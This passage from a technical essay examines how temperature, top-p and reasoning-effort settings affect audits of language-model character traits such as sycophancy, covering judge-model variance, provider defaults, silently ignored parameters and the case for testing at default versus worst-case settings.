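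The gap was much smaller when the model had few possible answers. On MixEval, which asks for short answers, Qwen2-7B scored 76.2 with and without sampling. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the comparison, lost at most about 5 points from sampling on any of the six main benchmarks. The objection is therefore weaker for a multiple-choice questionnaire given to a strong model than for long replies from a weak one. But these results come from 2024 models and tests of ability. Sampling tends to hurt accuracy because a calculation or a program has many ways to go wrong, and there is no comparable reason to expect it to make a model more or less flattering.

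### Scoring from the token probabilities

A more careful version of the one-setting view uses the model's probabilities instead of picking tokens, which gives exact scores for one-token answers. If a model rates a questionnaire item 4 with 60% probability and 5 with 40%, greedy decoding reports a 4, while the expected score is 4.4. Using probabilities also makes rounding errors almost harmless. A tiny change in the logits might lower the probability of a 4 from 50.1% to 49.9%, which would change the greedy answer from 4 to 5 but move the expected score by only 0.002.

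In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) used token probabilities to test 18 models, seeking a method that was "reproducible, yet flexible enough to facilitate formal testing". For each item, they calculated the log-probability of every answer on the rating scale as a continuation of the prompt, then ranked the answers to find the model's choice. Each item had its own prompt, so earlier items could not influence later ones, and no reply was unreadable because only the listed answers counted. Like Huang and colleagues, they varied the prompts, combining 50 short biographies with different instructions to give each test 1,250 times.

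However, ranking the answers keeps only the most likely one. This amounts to greedy decoding among five options and discards the 40% chance of a 5 in the example above. An auditor who has the probabilities can avoid this loss by using them to compute a weighted average score. When Huang and colleagues compared scores from written answers with scores from predicted probabilities, the averages over their 2,500 prompts did not differ significantly.

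Whole replies are harder to score. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) used 104 real requests, such as dilemmas from advice columns, each with five prepared replies. An earlier study had asked 681 people how closely each reply matched their own thinking and used their questionnaire scores to link replies to traits. Song, Choi and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, adding up each model's log-probabilities for all the tokens in each reply. A model's agreeableness score is the average of these sums over the replies linked to agreeableness, with every request weighted equally.

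A long and a short Big Five questionnaire ranked a model's traits in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.77, but the scores from prepared replies had a correlation of only 0.26 with the long questionnaire and 0.11 with the short one. The models could easily identify which trait a questionnaire item was about, but could almost never do so for the prepared replies. When the team reworded the long questionnaire to make its purpose less obvious, the models answered less consistently. A questionnaire score can therefore be repeatable but a poor guide to how a model answers ordinary requests.

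This method shows which of five prepared replies a model favours, but not how often the model's own replies would show the trait, because the five cover very little of what it might write. Song, Choi and colleagues checked that the prepared replies were plausible by ranking them among ten that the model had written itself at T = 1, and the best prepared reply typically came fourth out of fifteen. They acknowledge that the method does not capture traits in freely written text.

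Scoring traits by token probability has two further practical limits. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the probability of the answer depends on reasoning that must be sampled first. Many interfaces to closed models also withhold token probabilities. Developers can still use them internally, but outside auditors have to count traits in sampled replies.

### The judge's own temperature

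A judge model also has decoding settings, and the case for making it repeatable is stronger than for the tested model. Variation in whether the tested model flatters from run to run is part of what the audit measures, but a judge that calls the same reply flattery on one run and not on the next must be wrong at least once.

Random errors by the judge also do not cancel out when deviations are rare. Suppose the true deviation rate is 3% and the judge reverses 5% of its verdicts at random. It misses a few real deviations but wrongly flags 5% of the 97% of replies that were fine, so the measured rate is 7.7%. Adding more prompts would reduce the uncertainty around 7.7% without bringing the estimate closer to 3%.

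In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) found this kind of randomness in aisev, an open-source safety testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Its code called the judge without setting a temperature, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on borderline items disagreed up to about half the time. Setting the temperature to 0 helped, but verdicts on one or two of the seven borderline items still changed across 690 calls to models from two providers. This happened even with top-k at 1, which leaves only one token to choose. Tamba chose to study borderline items, so these figures overstate the instability of ordinary verdicts. But a few such items may decide whether a model near its pass threshold passes or fails.

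Temperature 0 helps some judges more than others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of reversed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), GPT-5.4 checked the quality of engineering requirements, and its results varied between runs about as much at temperature 0 as at 1. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) had Kimi K3 grade the same 100 replies four times at temperature 0. Kimi K3 accepted 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them, so a pass mark of 50 would have given two passes and two failures.

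Lowering the temperature can make a judge model more consistent without making it more accurate. In *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) had Google's gemma-3-27b grade single answers at several temperatures, ten times each. Its consistency score fell from 0.98 at T = 0.01 to 0.87 at T = 1 and 0.74 at T = 3, but it agreed with human raters about half the time at all three temperatures (0.51, 0.50 and 0.49).

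Collecting several verdicts on each reply is an alternative to a temperature of 0, which some newer models no longer accept. OpenAI's Model Spec suite already takes the median of five scores. If each verdict has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a majority of five is wrong only about 0.1% of the time, and the measured rate in the earlier example falls from 7.7% to 3.1%. Repetition helps least with borderline replies, because a judge that is evenly split on a reply will often produce a majority for either side. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) offers some support for averaging in a test of flattery. The typical spread of a judge's five scores for one reply grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average scores ranked replies by sycophancy equally well at both.

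Replacing the judge can affect scores more than rerunning it. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), up to one verdict in six changed when the same judge graded the same work again. These changes explained almost none of the variation in scores, while the choice of judge explained 11% to 24%. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the tested systems in the same order as GPT-5.5 but scored them about 11.5 points higher, so a pass threshold chosen with one judge would have to be reset for the other.

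## The case for the deployed defaults

Supporters of testing at the deployed defaults argue that the claims in an audit are about the behaviour people encounter. For example, a developer that promises its assistant will not flatter people is making a promise about the replies those people receive. Since most people use the model at its default settings, supporters conclude that the rate of a behaviour at those settings is the one that matters.

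The first premise fits most character audits, because their criteria come from documents like OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe an assistant in use. It fits less well when a researcher only wants to compare two sets of weights, because that requires matched settings, which need not be the defaults.

Some evidence supports the second premise. Chat apps rarely offer a temperature control, and programmers often leave the setting alone. *DeepSeek V3 0324*, the 2025 model card for an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, justifies one design decision on the grounds that "many users use the default temperature 1.0 in API call", though it gives no figure. But when an operator picks a temperature for a product with a million users, all of them get that setting by default, and it may not be the developer's default.

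The conclusion also depends on the remaining traffic being either small or similar to the traffic audited. Suppose 90% of replies come from the developer's default, where the deviation rate is 3%, and 10% come from products that use a higher temperature, where it is 20%. The rate over all replies is then 4.7%, and 43% of the deviations occur in the 10% of traffic that the audit skipped.

### Why a lower temperature is a poor way to reduce noise

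Greedy decoding was attractive mainly because it removes sampling noise. Under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose unless the aim is to study the model at the new temperature.

Miller treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool that the auditor could have used. The measured rate then varies for two reasons: which prompts the auditor happened to pick, and which replies the model happened to give. If x is the probability of the trait on a prompt, σ² is the variance of single replies to that prompt, and n is the number of prompts, then with one reply per prompt

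Var(measured rate) = (Var(x) + average σ²) ÷ n.

Greedy decoding reduces σ² to zero, but it also changes x. In Miller's first example, a single two-way choice decides the outcome for each prompt, and at T = 1 the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Var(x) is then 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6, for a total variance of 1/4. Greedy decoding rounds every probability to 0 or 1, which raises Var(x) to 1/4 and leaves the total unchanged.

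With 100 prompts and one reply to each, the standard error is 5 percentage points both at T = 1 and under greedy decoding. At T = 1, the auditor can reduce it to 3.0 points by collecting 20 replies per prompt. Under greedy decoding, the extra replies are copies of the first, so the standard error stays at 5 points.

In Miller's second example, greedy decoding also biases the result. If the probabilities at T = 1 are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the true rate is 67%, but three quarters of that range lies above one half, so greedy decoding gives 75%. Adding prompts does not remove this bias. Greedy decoding can miss a rare trait entirely, because it never shows the less likely side of a two-way choice.

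Someone who favours greedy decoding can reject the idea that the prompts are a sample from a larger pool. If an audit suite has one prompt for each clause of a specification, and the auditor only wants a result for those prompts, the choice of prompts adds no random error and greedy decoding has no sampling error. This answers the point about variance, but the bias remains. Miller recommends computing expected scores from token probabilities where possible, and otherwise averaging several replies to each prompt. To compare two models, an auditor can subtract their scores prompt by prompt. In Miller's example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this removes a third of the variance in the difference without changing the temperature.

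Later statistical work has refined the method more than it has challenged the advice. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates "prediction noise" from "data noise" along the same lines and measures both across millions of answers. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual formula for error bars, which Miller recommends, is unreliable for small tests. A suite for a single character criterion may well be that small, but their objection does not affect the argument about temperature.

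Seryakov, who wrote an extension of Miller's paper, found that temperature can change the pattern of a result as well as its noise. Llama 3.1 8B chose a poker bet against an opponent with a given first name, 400 times per name, and Seryakov compared each name with a baseline of 1,000 runs with no name. At both T = 0.7 and T = 1, the model bet differently from the baseline against some names, but the names differed between the two temperatures, and so did the direction of some of the biases. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the test did not directly compare the temperatures, and with ten names, some can be statistically significant at only one temperature by chance. If the finding holds, it supports Miller's warning, but it also means that a result at the default may be a poor guide to results at any other setting.

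There can also be an engineering reason to keep the default temperature. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. An auditor who sets a Gemini 3 model's temperature to 0 for repeatability may therefore score a malfunction that ordinary users never see, though Google gives no rates for these failures.

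### What the defaults are

For closed models, the published defaults are mostly 1.0. Anthropic's programming interface rejects any other temperature on Claude models released after Opus 4.6, according to Real Python, a programming tutorial site. Anthropic confirms that a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error on Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The October 2026 entry for Haiku 5.5 in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* warns that code written for Haiku 4.5 can fail for the same reason. The RubyDoc.info documentation for Anthropic's Ruby software marks top-p and top-k as deprecated. Older Claude models still accept a temperature, and AWS's *Request and Response* lists a default of 1 for Claude on Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* gives a temperature range of 0 to 2 and warns that support differs between models, but its temperature entry lists no default.

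An open-weight model has no single default, because the developer recommends settings and each company that hosts the model chooses its own. For the August 2026 release of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the copy of the model card in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* recommends a temperature of 1.0, with top-p at 0.95 when the model works as an agent and 1.0 otherwise. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running the model with a widely used program, recommends the same temperature. Tencent Cloud also uses a temperature of 1.0 in its hosted version of V4.

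Other hosts set different defaults. Atlas Cloud's *DeepSeek V3 0324* lists a default temperature of 0.7 for a model that DeepSeek ran at 0.3 in its own app, and EmpirioLabs' *deepseek-v3-2* combines 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, defaults to 0.8, according to LangChain, whose software connects to it.

| Model and where it runs | Temperature | Top-p | Documented by |
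|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models after Opus 4.6, Anthropic's interface | 1.0, fixed | Cannot be set | Real Python, RubyDoc.info |
| Claude models that accept a temperature, Amazon Bedrock | 1.0 | Not given | AWS |
| Gemini 3 family, Google's interface | 1.0 | Not given | Google |
| OpenAI models, Chat Completions interface | Not given | Not given | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, user's own hardware | 1.0 recommended | 0.95 for agents, otherwise 1.0 | FriendliAI |
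| DeepSeek V4, Tencent Cloud | 1.0 | Not given | Tencent Cloud |
| DeepSeek V3.2, EmpirioLabs | 0.7 | 0.9 | EmpirioLabs |
| DeepSeek V3-0324, DeepSeek's app in 2025 | 0.3 | Not given | *DeepSeek V3 0324* |
| DeepSeek V3-0324, Atlas Cloud | 0.7 | 1.0 | Atlas Cloud |
| Qwen3 family, recommended settings | 0.6 | 0.95, with top-k at 20 | Gu and colleagues |
| Local models through Ollama | 0.8 | Not given | LangChain |

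These differences are large enough to matter. If V3-0324, given a two-way choice, flattered the user 5% of the time at T = 1, it would do so 1.5% of the time at Atlas Cloud's default and about once in 18,000 times in DeepSeek's app. A trait that appeared 70% of the time at T = 1 would become more common, rising to 77% on Atlas Cloud and 94% in the app. Both services could truthfully describe their results as V3-0324's character at its default.

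### Settings that providers rescale or ignore

The number that an auditor sends is not always the number that the sampler uses. In 2025 DeepSeek wanted its interface to run at the temperature it thought best for the model, 0.3, even though many customers were sending 1.0. It therefore converted the requested temperature as follows:

- from 0 to 1, model temperature = requested temperature × 0.3
- above 1 and up to 2, model temperature = requested temperature − 0.7

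A request for 1.0 therefore ran at 0.3, and a request for 0.7 ran at 0.21. An auditor who wanted to sample from the model's unmodified probabilities had to request 1.7. Increasing the request from 0 to 1 raised the actual temperature by only 0.3, while increasing it from 1 to 2 raised it by 1.0. An older DeepSeek page, preserved in Apidog's *The Temperature Parameter*, recommended 1.3 for conversation, which this conversion would turn into 0.6.

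If someone had compared V3-0324 on DeepSeek's interface with a downloaded copy, setting both to temperature 1.0, the first would have run at T = 0.3 and the second at T = 1. Reporting both as "temperature 1.0" would have hidden this confound.

By default, DeepSeek's current models reason before they answer, and the interface ignores temperature when they do. DeepSeek's *思考模式* ("Thinking Mode"), the Chinese documentation as of late November 2026, says that sending a temperature causes no error and has no effect. It does not mention the old conversion, so it is unclear whether any of it still applies when the customer turns reasoning off. An auditor could investigate by running the downloaded weights at 0.3 and at 1.0 and checking which set of replies looks more like the interface's.

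For DeepSeek's Flash model, the interface raises any top-p below 0.95 to 0.95 when reasoning is on, and always uses 1.0 when reasoning is off. For V4 Pro, it uses the customer's top-p only when reasoning is off. When reasoning is on, it uses 0.95 if the request includes tools and 1.0 if it doesn't.

Silently ignoring a setting like this is worse for an audit than returning an error. An auditor could test DeepSeek's reasoning mode at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, get nearly the same deviation rate each time, and conclude that the model's character is stable across temperatures, even though all four runs used the same one. The risk also depends on the route to the model. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, ignores sampling settings for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Anthropic's own interface would return an error for a non-default temperature.

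### What published tests do and what official guidance asks

Some tests use the defaults on purpose, while others inherit them by leaving settings unspecified. Gu and colleagues report their Qwen3 settings and say they followed the recommended ones. They also prioritized sampled answers over raw probabilities, arguing that sampled outputs "better reflect deployed behavior". Guo and Wolfe's suite leaves the temperature blank. This can be a reasonable way to test a product as customers receive it, but the report should still record the default value where the provider publishes one, because it may be different a year later.

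Outside auditors can no longer choose the temperature for recent Claude models. When such a model serves as the judge, its verdicts may vary between runs, and Tamba recommends publishing how often they change beside the scores. Some older series of results also can't be continued unchanged. If an auditor tested Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 and can test Opus 4.7 only at 1.0, temperature becomes a confound. The auditor can remove it by retesting Opus 4.6 at 1.0 before Anthropic retires the model.

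Official guidance supports, in general terms, testing models under real conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) asks for performance to be demonstrated "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks developers who evaluate systemic risks to match the expected context of use, for example by using equivalent tools and scaffolding (the software around a model). An auditor could reasonably extend either passage to temperature. But the European code also asks developers to match the results that people misusing a model could get from it, and those people have no reason to keep the default settings.

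### Defaults that nobody publishes

Critics of this view point out that most chat products do not disclose their decoding settings. DeepSeek's 2025 model card was unusual in giving both the app's temperature and its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. Without such disclosure, an auditor who tests through the API can only assume that the app behaves the same way.

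The usual reply is that an auditor can test under a setting without knowing it. Typing the prompts into the app and counting the flattering responses gives a valid rate for the product. But if the app is more flattering than the programming interface, the auditor may not be able to tell whether the cause is the temperature, the system prompt or something else. Outside researchers would also struggle to repeat the test. A report based on the programming interface should present its result as evidence about the app, not as a measurement of it.

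### One model, many defaults

The variety in the table raises a harder problem, because a phrase like "the default for V3-0324" has no single meaning. Defenders of the view can answer that an audit should name the host as well as the model, and that the most widely used service should come first. This works for a buyer choosing a service but poorly for a verdict on the model itself, since usage figures are seldom public and anyone can set up a new host at any time. The developer's recommended setting is a sensible tie-breaker, but Atlas Cloud's 0.7 shows that hosts don't always follow it.

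The problem is now smaller for closed models that fix their sampling controls. Every customer of Claude Opus 4.8 uses the same temperature, so testing at the deployed default temperature is now the same as testing at one standard temperature. Other defaults still differ between models. Google sets reasoning to high by default on Gemini 3.1 Pro but to minimal on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The reasoning level is not a decoding setting, but it can also affect a reply, and an audit "at the defaults" includes it.

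### Defaults that change

Suppose a developer lowers a chat product's temperature from 1 to 0.7 without announcing it, and the product's rate of flattery drops by more than two thirds. An auditor who tests the product every quarter might attribute the drop to better training, although the weights have not changed.

Documented changes show that this can happen quickly. In summer 2026, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the English version of the same guide, stated that top-p had no effect when reasoning was on. By late November, top-p had a limited effect in the Flash model. V4 Pro also went from treating a request for "low" reasoning effort as "high" to treating it as "low", so an auditor who sent the same request in both periods would have tested two different amounts of reasoning.

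Anthropic has changed how it picks tokens in models that were already in use. On November 3, 2026, it announced that text from Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5 carries a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets software recognise Claude's writing. Raschka's *Claude text watermarking* explains that a secret key and the preceding tokens determine scores for the candidate tokens, and the sampler leans towards those with favourable scores. Whether this shifts any trait rate is unknown, and the effect may well be negligible. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that text from some older models, including Sonnet 4.6, may not reliably carry the watermark at non-default settings. A comparison of Sonnet 4.6 at its default temperature with the same model at T = 0.5 may therefore change the watermarking as well as the temperature.

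Defenders of the defaults can reply that the quarterly audit was right about the product, because users did receive less flattery. The mistake was to credit the training. An auditor can guard against it by also testing a reference, such as the same model through an interface where the temperature is known. If only the product's rate changes, the weights are an unlikely cause. OpenAI's interface has offered a more direct check, a "system fingerprint" that customers can monitor for changes in the underlying setup, but OpenAI describes it as part of its seed feature, which it has deprecated. An auditor of an open-weights model can keep the original files and rerun them at the old and new settings, but if the model is closed and its sampler is hidden, the auditor depends on the developer to announce the change.

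## The case for the worst setting a user or operator can select

An audit at the default settings does not measure the deviation rate in products whose operators have changed those settings. Supporters of worst-case testing also argue that a developer should answer for the model's behaviour at every setting its customers can choose, because the developer decides which settings those are. On this view, a model passes only if its deviation rate is at or below the threshold at every selectable setting.

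The argument is strongest when the person who picks the setting is not the person who reads the replies. Suppose a company raises the temperature to make its writing assistant livelier. Its customers never see the control and may not know which model they are using. In the earlier example, the deviation rate over all replies was 4.7%, which would pass a threshold of 5%. But the rate was 20% for customers of the products running at a higher temperature, which supplied 10% of replies. The effect may not be limited to traits like flattery, since researchers reported in 2023 that changing decoding settings alone could weaken the safety training of open-weight models of the time.

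Developers can object that operators should answer for the settings they choose. That is reasonable when an operator writes "praise everything the user sends" into the system prompt, which is a request for flattery. It is less convincing for temperature, because an operator who changes it to get livelier prose has not asked for flattery and may not know that temperature affects it. The developer, however, can test the whole temperature range before release and cap it. A worst-case audit can therefore exclude instructions that request the trait and still cover settings that people change for other reasons.

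The worst setting is sometimes the lowest temperature rather than the highest. In the mixed audit of 90 easy and 10 hard prompts, the overall deviation rate peaked at 22.8% at T = 2, but the hard prompts did worst under greedy decoding, where all 10 produced deviations. An auditor therefore has to search both ends of the range and decide whether one setting must apply to every prompt. If the auditor takes the worst setting for each prompt separately, the rate rises to 26.8%. The 22.8% figure suits an operator, who normally picks one setting for a whole product, while the 26.8% figure suits a user who can adjust the temperature between questions.

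### What customers can still select

Anthropic began removing the choice of sampling settings with Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16, 2026. Setting temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value causes an error on that model, on Opus 4.8 and on Sonnet 5, which was released on June 30. In August the company also dropped the three parameters from the main functions of its Python software. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, which lists the changes that can break code written for Opus 5, does not describe a return of the sampling controls, so the restriction presumably still applies. That would fit Real Python's account that it covers every Claude model after Opus 4.6.

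OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so customers cannot adjust the sampling on those two models. Developers can also request token probabilities, which some audits use for exact scoring, only when reasoning is off.

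Google deprecated the three parameters on July 21, 2026, when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Both models accept a temperature, but it has no effect, and Google warns that future generations will return an error. In its migration guide for the four Gemini 4 models released in October and November, Google tells customers to remove the parameters but does not state what happens to a request that still includes them. The guide does specify an error for an outdated reasoning setting, and its general tips still suggest adjusting the sampling parameters. An auditor would have to send a request with a temperature to find out how Gemini 4 handles it.

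Users and operators can also have different settings available to them. In May 2026, developers on Google's forum asked *Was temperature and topP removal intentional?* after the controls disappeared from Google's web interface for Gemini 3.5 Flash. One replied that the settings were still adjustable through the API. The worst setting then available to an operator could have been worse than any available to someone using Google's website.

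Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still choose its sampling settings. For Google's Gemma 4, for example, the chipmaker NVIDIA recommends a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64, but users can set other values. LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, lists the same three numbers as configuration options. EmpirioLabs, which hosts the model for customers, accepts any temperature from 0 to 2.

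| Model | Effect of a custom temperature | Where the decoding worst case lies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | Error | At the default |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | At the default |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Supported only with reasoning off | Needs a search with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored | At the default |
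| Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen, Neon | Not documented | Probably at the default |
| Gemma 4 (open weights) | Applied | Needs a search |

If customers can use only one decoding setting, that setting is also the worst they can select. For most of the leading closed models, then, an audit at the deployed default is also a worst-case audit for decoding, and supporters of the two views have no reason to disagree about which decoding setting to test.

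Critics can point out that the worst-case rule rewards developers for removing controls. Suppose a closed model deviates in 4% of replies at its only setting, and an open-weight model deviates in 3% at its default and 12% at T = 1.5. At a threshold of 5%, the closed model passes and the open one fails, despite doing better at its default. If the closed model's rate had also reached 12% at T = 1.5 before its developer fixed the temperature, removing the control would by itself have turned a fail into a pass. Supporters can answer that this is a real improvement, because customers can no longer get the 12% rate. The size of the improvement depends on how many customers had been using such settings, which the developers do not publish. Google tells customers that the model manages its own sampling "for optimal results" and does not present the change as a safety measure.

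Open-weight models pose a further problem because anyone who can change the temperature can also retrain the model, and retraining could produce almost any character. If the developer is responsible for everything users can do, no open-weight model could pass. The view therefore needs a narrower rule. A sensible one would cover changes that people routinely make without trying to alter the model's character, such as moving a temperature slider, and leave retraining to a separate test.

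### Requests that have no effect

Some Gemini models, like DeepSeek's reasoning mode, ignore the temperature in a request and still return an ordinary reply, so an auditor may report a setting that the model never used. Schmalbach, a software developer who wrote about the Gemini change, warns that a successful request does not show that an application still behaves as it did when those settings took effect.

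An interface can treat similar parameters differently. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, a custom temperature has no effect, but a custom frequency or presence penalty, which makes repeated words less likely, causes an error. An auditor who sends both, gets an error, and then gets a reply after removing the penalty could easily conclude that the temperature took effect.

The model behind a name can also change. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent Gemini API requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An audit script that requests Gemini 3.5 Flash at temperature 0 still runs, but it now tests Gemini 3.6 Flash at its default temperature. An audit that uses Gemini 3.6 Flash to mark replies would likewise be wrong to report that the judge ran at temperature 0, and the judge's verdicts may vary more than readers expect.

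Intermediaries can also drop a setting. OpenRouter ignores sampling parameters for Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, and until June 22, 2026, it ignored its general reasoning-effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models. Anyone who used that setting before then to compare low and high effort would have run the model at the same effort both times, so similar results would not have shown that its character was stable across effort levels.

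The simplest check is to repeat a short question at temperature 0 and at the default, using a question whose answer varies at the default. If the most likely answer has a probability of 50% at the default, 20 requests at that setting will all return it only about once in a million times, so 20 identical replies at temperature 0 are good evidence that the setting worked. If the probability is 99%, all 20 replies will match 82% of the time even when the interface ignores the setting. A few differences at temperature 0 do not prove that the interface ignored it, because rounding can change the result when two answers are nearly tied.

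The odds formula can also reveal a temperature that the provider has rescaled. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" 80% of the time at T = 1, which is odds of 4 to 1, and each answer is a single token. At T = 0.5, with no truncation, the odds should be 16 to 1, so "yes" should appear in 94% of replies. If an auditor requests T = 0.5 and still gets about 80% over 200 replies, the setting probably had no effect. A rate of about 99% would suggest that the model was running near T = 0.3. In general, the temperature in use is

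T = ln(odds at T = 1) ÷ ln(odds observed).

This requires a rate from a run known to be at T = 1. For an open-weight model, the auditor can get one by running the downloaded weights. For a closed model, the best substitute is usually the provider's documented default.

### Old results at temperature 0

Many older audits used temperature 0, and auditors can't repeat them on models that no longer accept that setting. Comparing an old version at 0 with a new one at the default can hide an improvement. In the mixed audit, the model's deviation rate was 10% under greedy decoding and 11.5% at T = 1. If its successor scored 10% at T = 1, the developer might compare that with the old greedy figure and report no change, even though the rate at T = 1 had fallen by 1.5 percentage points.

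Auditors may not have long to rerun the old version at the new version's setting. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, and requests for it now fail, though researchers can apply for continued access. In September, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who already used them. An auditor who expects to compare versions later should therefore run the current one at its default now, even if the main results use another temperature.

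An auditor can run OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra at temperature 0 only with reasoning turned off. The model defaults to medium reasoning effort, so comparing the temperature-0 run with a default run confounds the effects of temperature and reasoning. To isolate temperature, the auditor needs to compare the temperature-0 run with one that has reasoning off and the temperature left at its default.

### Gibberish and plausible use

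The usual objection to worst-case testing is that extreme settings produce gibberish, which reveals nothing about a model's character. The studies of rating scales support the claim about gibberish, since many models gave unusable answers at T = 2 and some did at T = 1.5. A search for the highest deviation rate could easily end at a setting where the model barely writes sentences.

Gibberish can raise or lower the measured deviation rate, depending on how the criterion is worded. Suppose a model follows its specification in every readable reply, but 30% of its replies at T = 2 are nonsense. If the criterion is "does not flatter the user's work", a nonsense reply passes because it contains no flattery, and the deviation rate is zero. The same reply fails under "gives constructive feedback", which makes the rate 30%, but neither rate measures the model's character.

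A worst-case audit therefore needs a coherence check. A judge, or a person, decides whether each reply is readable and answers the request, without scoring its character. The auditor then searches only the settings at which nearly all replies pass, for example those with a pass rate within two percentage points of the default's. Discarding the unreadable replies at a very high temperature is a poor substitute. If 600 of 1,000 replies are readable and 90 of those flatter the user, the rate of flattery is 15% among readable replies and 9% overall. But no operator would ship a product that gave nonsense 40% of the time, so neither rate reflects what users would experience.

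The objection is also weaker when users combine settings. LM Studio's configuration for Gemma 4 sets top-k to 64, so someone who raises only the temperature still draws from at most 64 tokens at each step. The top-k limit removes most of the unlikely tokens that could derail a reply, while the higher temperature makes the less likely of the remaining tokens more probable. In the haiku example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 and setting top-p to 0.9 increases the probability of "perfect" from 6.8% to 14% and excludes "genius". The worst readable setting may therefore be a high temperature with some truncation, which an auditor who varies only one control would miss.

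Readability alone may still leave the range too wide. The published defaults and recommendations for DeepSeek models run from 0.3 to 1.3, and local software makes it easy to choose 0. A search from 0 to 1.3 would cover these settings. Many services allow values up to 2, but an auditor who searches above 1.3 should have some reason to think that operators use those values. In the mixed audit, the highest deviation rate is 15.0% if the range stops at T = 1.3, 17.5% if it stops at 1.5 and 22.8% if it stops at 2. An auditor who sees these figures before setting the limit can choose one that gives a particular verdict, so the limit should be fixed in advance. Even within a fixed range, the highest measured rate tends to overstate the true maximum because of sampling noise.

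Tests for deliberate misuse should extend beyond the settings people would plausibly use, because someone who wants a harmful answer can discard the gibberish and try again. If only 5% of replies at some extreme setting are both readable and harmful, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Flattery is different because the person being flattered usually did not choose the setting and is not searching for the worst reply. Most character criteria resemble flattery in this respect, but a specification that also covers dangerous assistance needs tests at a wider range of settings for those clauses.

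### Reasoning effort as the new control

Operators of the latest closed models can still change how much a model reasons. Anthropic describes effort as the primary control for Claude Opus 5, with five levels from "low" to "max". GPT-6.1 Sol has the same five. Google calls its version the thinking level, and the *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list four for Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* suggests the thinking level as one of two replacements for the sampling settings when developers want more predictable output.

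Effort changes the reasoning that the model writes before its reply, which alters the probabilities of the tokens in that reply. A decoding setting only changes how the software picks a token from a given set of probabilities, so its effect is easier to predict. Temperature cannot make "Your poem is charming" followed by a full stop more likely than the same words followed by "but" if the model prefers "but". Extra reasoning could reverse the model's preference in either direction. The model might count the syllables and notice the fault, which would favour "but", or reason that the user wants encouragement, which would favour the full stop. No formula converts a deviation rate at low effort into one at high effort, so auditors have to measure both.

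The case for worst-case testing applies here because operators have ordinary reasons to change the default. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* recommends low effort for real-time chat and for writing drafts, although the model's default is medium. An operator who follows this advice could be running a chat product or a writing assistant, where flattery matters most, at an effort level that an audit of the default would not cover.

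The guides from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe effort mainly in terms of speed, cost and the quality of work on hard tasks, and give no figures for its effect on traits such as flattery. Google warns customers moving from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to Gemini 3.5 Flash that the default effort has dropped from high to medium. It also offers a system instruction to use if the new model shows signs of sycophancy, which tells the model to avoid superlatives such as "flawlessly" and not to compliment the user excessively. Google does not link the lower default to sycophancy, and the two may be unrelated. But an operator who noticed more flattery after switching would need to test the new model at high effort to tell whether the new weights or the lower effort caused it.

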